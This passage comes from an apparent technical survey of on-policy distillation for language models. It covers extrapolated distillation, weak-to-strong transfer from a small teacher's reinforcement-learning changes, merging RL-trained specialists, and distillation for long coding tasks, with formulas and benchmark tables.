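At $\kappa = 1$, the best student is identical to the teacher. Smaller values place it between the reference and the teacher, while larger values move it past the teacher in the same direction. Suppose a problem has two possible methods, and reinforcement learning raised the teacher's probability of choosing the better one from 0.3 to 0.6. The best student chooses that method with probability 0.45 at $\kappa = 0.5$, 0.67 at $\kappa = 1.25$ and 0.74 at $\kappa = 1.5$.

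In training, each token's advantage becomes

$$r_t + (\kappa-1)\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

When the student matches the teacher, $r_t$ is zero but the second term isn't, so the student keeps moving.

Extrapolating beyond the teacher can help if the teacher's own training didn't go far enough. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an exact optimum. If the teacher had reached it, a student trained with $\kappa$ would reach the optimum for the same reward with the penalty divided by $\kappa$. Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly. It also changes behaviors unrelated to the reward, and extrapolation exaggerates those changes too.

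Yang and colleagues started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with long reasoning switched off. They used GRPO to train one copy on mathematics and another on programming, then distilled these specialists into the original model, separately and together. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics and three programming benchmarks.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
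| Student before distillation | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Specialist teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| One teacher, ordinary distillation | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| One teacher, κ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |
| Both teachers, ordinary distillation | 46.4 | 60.6 |
| Both teachers, κ = 1.25 | 47.7 | 62.0 |

Another 100 steps of GRPO raised the mathematics teacher only to 46.9, while extrapolation reached 48.0 in 50 steps, so the student's lead doesn't come just from an undertrained teacher. But the lead is small, and ordinary distillation also appeared to beat the teacher by 2.7 points on AIME 2024, which suggests these scores can vary that much by chance. The researchers also chose $\kappa = 1.25$ after comparing several values on the same benchmarks. At 1.5, training could become unstable. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student then exploits tokens with unusually large differences between teacher and reference. The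 student's responses also grew longer as $\kappa$ increased.

Extrapolation improved students smaller than their teacher, but they still scored below it. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher that scored 59.7 on mathematics, a 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 23.1 with ordinary distillation and 25.4 with extrapolation. A 4-billion-parameter student scored 42.6 with ordinary distillation and 45.3 with extrapolation.

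For such pairs, the usual reference is a poor choice, because a large teacher differs from a small student in many ways besides its reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues therefore used the teacher from before its reinforcement learning as the reference, which further improved results for a 1.7-billion-parameter student with 4-billion-parameter teachers. This takes more computation and requires a copy of that earlier version, which they couldn't get for the 30-billion-parameter model.

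### Learning from what changed in a weaker teacher

The difference between two versions of a teacher can be useful even when the teacher is worse than the student. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, run reinforcement learning on a small model and pass on only what it changed. Their reward for token $v$ after prefix $c$ is

$$d(v \mid c) = \log \pi_{\text{after}}(v \mid c) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(v \mid c),$$

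where the two models are the small teacher after and before its reinforcement learning. A KL penalty of strength $\alpha$ keeps the student near its own starting version, $\pi_0$. For whole responses, the best student is

$$\pi_S(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Suppose a strong student chooses the better of two methods with probability 0.7, and reinforcement learning has raised the small teacher's probability of choosing it from 0.2 to 0.4. Ordinary distillation gives the better method a score of ln(0.4/0.7), or −0.56, so the student would learn to choose it less often. Direct On-Policy Distillation gives it a score of ln(0.4/0.2), or +0.69. With $\alpha = 1$, the optimal student would choose the better method with probability 0.86.

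In practice, the method scores the student's most likely tokens at each position and ignores how each token affects later scores. It also adjusts $\alpha$ during training, because the size of the teacher's change depends on how its developers trained it and may not suit the student.

The main teacher was a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, before and after reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy on AIME.

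| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher before reinforcement learning | 28.5 | 24.0 |
| Teacher after reinforcement learning | 51.3 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |

The two larger students improved even though they were already better than the teacher. When Feng and colleagues instead used ordinary distillation on the 7-billion-parameter student, its AIME 2024 score fell from 56.7 to about 50, close to the teacher's. A second teacher pair, trained with a different recipe and different data, improved two of these students by 4.5 to 10.7 points.

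The transfer took about 4 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours, not counting the reinforcement learning already done on the small model. Feng and colleagues report that 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours on 32 GPUs for the small DeepSeek model and about 320 hours for the 7-billion-parameter one. Training the small model and transferring the change would therefore take about half as many GPU-hours as training the larger model directly. In most of their comparisons, this approach also gave higher accuracy than direct training at a similar elapsed time, although a teacher taken after only 300 steps had less improvement to transfer.

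The reward becomes unreliable when the student writes text that is unlikely under both versions of the teacher, since two tiny probabilities can have a large ratio. Short rollouts limit this problem. After 40 steps with rollouts of about 2,000 tokens, Qwen3 1.7B averaged 48.8 on the two AIME tests, compared with 45.6 with rollouts of about 6,000 tokens. The longer rollouts moved the student further in the direction of the teacher's change, but the extra movement didn't improve its accuracy.

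### Which habits the subtraction removes

The subtraction should cancel any habit that reinforcement learning left unchanged, such as the small model's phrasing, formatting, preferred language or recurring mistakes. If the teacher gives "Hmm" a probability of 0.02 both before and after its training, $d$ is zero. Under ordinary distillation, a student that gives "Hmm" a probability of 0.10 would get a score of −1.61 for writing it. But the subtraction can't remove habits that reinforcement learning produced, so if the teacher learned to write longer responses, the student can learn this too.

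Feng and colleagues tested the cancellation only indirectly. For students from a different model family, the overlap ratio with the teacher stayed fairly low as accuracy rose, and overlap with the teacher's earlier version didn't rise to compensate, so these students weren't improving by becoming generally more like the small model. Their entropy didn't collapse either. But neither overlap nor entropy identifies particular habits, and the main analysis doesn't count phrases, languages or expressions of doubt. A direct test would take a habit that both versions of the teacher share and compare how often the student uses it after ordinary distillation and after the new method.

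### Reinforcement learning makes specialists and distillation merges them

Several developers now use the two kinds of feedback in sequence. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes three stages:

1. The developers fine-tune a base model on millions of examples of conversation, reasoning, programming and agent tasks.
2. They train copies of it separately with reinforcement learning, each on one kind of task, such as mathematics, programming or web search.
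3. The fine-tuned model from the first stage writes rollouts on a mixture of tasks. The specialist for each task scores them, and an outcome reward can supplement its scores.

The teacher for a task can also be a fine-tuned model or an unchanged copy of the student. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | Student before merging | Best teacher | Student after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
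| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

Merging preserved nearly all of the specialists' skill in mathematics and programming, but only a third of the web-search gain. The search teacher was the only one in the full comparison trained by fine-tuning alone, which fits the earlier evidence that students learn most easily from versions of themselves trained with reinforcement learning. Creative writing got worse, even though the student itself was the best teacher for it.

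*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same company, compares this approach with others on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The researchers trained specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, then measured how much of each specialist's improvement the final model retained. Their own distillation runs used no outcome reward.

| Method | Average share of the specialists' improvement |
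|---|---|
| On-policy distillation from the specialists | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning on all three subjects together | 88% |
| Adding the specialists' weight changes to the original model | 86% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' text | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning on one subject after another | 78% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 33% |

Distillation did best on average but not on every benchmark. On software engineering, it beat joint reinforcement learning by 1.6 points, or eight of 500 problems in a single evaluation. Distillation also needed far fewer rollouts, though that count excludes the rollouts used to train the specialists. A more practical advantage is that teams can develop specialists in parallel, and a failed run affects only one subject.

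The specialists need to come from the same starting model. When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with a stronger 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the student's AIME 2026 score fell to 51.6, below its starting score of 54.5. With top-k scoring, it fell below 1%.

The sequence can also repeat. Ma and colleagues trained new mathematics and instruction-following specialists from the merged model, then distilled them back into it. This raised the share of the original specialists' improvement that the merged model retained from 94% to 99%.

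Developers differ on whether the merging stage needs an outcome reward. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists into a 250-billion-parameter model with reverse KL as the only objective. Each rollout goes to only one teacher, so adding specialists doesn't increase the total scoring computation. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes merging four specialists with forward KL instead. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), Xiaomi kept the outcome reward for its later MiMo-V2.5 model, so the student isn't bound by the limits of any one teacher. An unchanged copy of the student also serves as the teacher on prompts where the other teachers would push the student toward unfamiliar outputs.

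*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* reports that DeepSeek-V4 used more than ten teachers and full-vocabulary scoring. It also cites GLM-5 as an example of merging through distillation.

### Teacher scores alone on long coding tasks

Software engineering suits combined feedback because tests can check the final code and a long task contains many separate decisions. *SWE-OPD* (He et al.) left out outcome rewards to test the teacher's scores alone. The student works in a real code repository, and its history of commands and results can exceed 128,000 tokens. The teacher sees the same history, but the loss covers only the tokens the student wrote, not the output of its commands. Training also included unsuccessful and unfinished attempts.

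For a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 student with a 27-billion-parameter teacher, the table compares the earlier sampled-token scoring results on the three SWE-bench tests with results from two other kinds of training.

| Training | Verified | Pro | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9 | 35.9 | 43.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's attempts | 54.8 | 34.5 | 40.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 59.2 | – | – |
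| Distillation, sampled token | 61.7 | 37.9 | 45.2 |

Distillation did better than the one reinforcement-learning result, but that comparison covers a single benchmark and doesn't control for compute. Fine-tuning made the student worse, perhaps because the training data included the teacher's failed attempts. The researchers expect training only on the successful attempts to recover part of the difference.

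The gains show that a teacher can give useful feedback even after the student has changed the files, although long histories increase the risk of drift. They don't show how well the method works when the student must solve problems that its teacher can't. He and colleagues leave adding outcome rewards to future work.

They also tested whether the student has to keep writing new rollouts. In a version that uses less compute, the student attempts all the tasks once before training, and the teacher scores those attempts once. By Song and Zheng's definition, this stops being on-policy after the first update. On a separate set of about 4,000 tasks, it reduced compute for the Qwen student from 1,024 to 416 GPU-hours. With sampled-token scoring, the student trained on these fixed attempts scored higher than with fresh rollouts on Verified (63.7% against 61.3%) and Multilingual (46.0% against 43.1%),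 but lower on Pro (36.5% against 38.7%). For GLM-4.5-Air, compute fell from 2,808 to 768 GPU-hours, and no benchmark score changed by more than 0.4 points.
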